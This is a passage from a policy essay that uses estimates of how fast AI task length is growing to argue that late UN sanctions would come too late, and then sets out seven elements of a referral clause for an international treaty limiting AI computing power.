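Sanctions on Iran came fifteen months after the finding against it. AI researchers often measure progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the doubling time for this measure at about four months, down from seven. At that rate, task length would double nearly four times in fifteen months, growing about thirteenfold. Anthropic says that in early 2026 its Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. Fifteen months of growth at that rate would raise this to about 160 hours, or four working weeks.

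The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar rates. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using results from the research non-profit METR, and 4.7 months for its own cyber tasks. In November 2025, AISI had estimated eight months for the cyber tasks. The increase over fifteen months would be about ninefold at 4.7 months and a little over fourfold at the older rate of seven months.

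The trend may not hold. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Its estimates for long tasks depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models already complete nearly all of them. Anthropic says progress could stall, for example if making models larger stopped improving them much or if chips and electricity ran short. It considers this unlikely, but it sells these models and so has a commercial interest in the question. Applying the four-month doubling rate to the 44 months between the second finding against North Korea and the first sanctions gives a two-thousandfold increase, a figure so large that it is mainly a reason not to extend such trends very far.

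An AI agreement that limited computing power would also slow the trend if most developers obeyed it, because they have improved their models partly by training them with more computing power. A violator would also have to keep training to make its illegal model thirteen times more capable, and late sanctions could still interfere with that. The thirteenfold figure is therefore most relevant if the first breach goes unpunished and others start to ignore the limit too.

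Even if the trend were much slower, fifteen months would be a long time compared with a training run. A cluster that could finish the illegal Abu Dhabi run in one month could repeat it fifteen times before the Council acted.

### What an AI referral clause should contain

The treaty's referral clause needs seven elements, and each has a case behind it.

1. **Who may trigger it.** The agency's board should be able to refer a case by two-thirds of the votes cast, without the accused voting. Its director should be able to refer a refusal to admit inspectors without asking the board. In Iran's case, both the IAEA's director and its Board used their discretion to wait. Any party could go to the Council directly, but only if the agency had missed its deadline, as a safeguard against unexamined accusations like Russia's biological weapons complaint of 2022.

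2. **Standard of proof.** The agency should need "reasonable grounds to believe" that a breach occurred, as the OPCW's investigators do. Russia demanded certainty over Syria, and a government that controls the evidence can always prevent certainty. A refusal to admit inspectors, like North Korea's in 1993, should count as a breach in itself. The "reasonable grounds" standard is too low to justify force or any other step that governments cannot reverse, so the automatic penalties should be ones that they can lift if the agency turns out to be wrong.

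3. **Deadline.** The agency should have 30 days to decide after its inspectors report a suspected breach, and the referral should go out the next day. The IAEA's Board took less than two months over North Korea in 1993, so this is ambitious but not absurd, though over Iran it took more than two years. If the board reaches no decision in time, the inspectors' report should go to the Council anyway, marked as unconfirmed.

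4. **Attribution.** The agency should have the power to name those responsible from the start, which the OPCW lacked until 2018. It should name the developer, the operator of the data centre and the governments of both, as well as the host state. Otherwise the United States could let the UAE take the blame for a run on machines that an American company operated.

5. **A simultaneous report to the Assembly.** An AI agreement should copy the IAEA's Statute, under which such reports also go to the General Assembly, and attach a draft recommendation on chip exports, so that the Assembly has something to vote on if a veto follows. That would save the months that the Assembly's committee spent working out the embargo on China in 1951.

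6. **Consequences that need no vote.** From the day of the finding, all parties should stop issuing licences for new chip exports to the violator and stop renting it large amounts of computing power. The measures would end when the agency confirmed that the violator had stopped the run and secured the model. The snapback clause for Iran is the precedent, but the duty should be in the treaty itself as well as in any Council resolution. Russia and China could then not argue that a dispute over the resolution had released them from it, although they could still break it. Against the United States or China, which would suffer less from such a ban, the other parties should also have the right to suspend the matching obligation.

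7. **Monitoring that needs no renewal.** Vetoes ended the monitoring bodies for Syria, North Korea and Iran when their mandates needed extending. The agency's inspectors should work for as long as the treaty lasts, and the monitoring of any penalties should continue until the penalties end. A permanent mandate would not have saved the Iran panel, though. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General had proposed members for it who never won approval. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, complained of delayed or refused appointments for the experts on Yemen and the Central African Republic too. The agency's director should therefore appoint the monitors, without needing the consent of any government.
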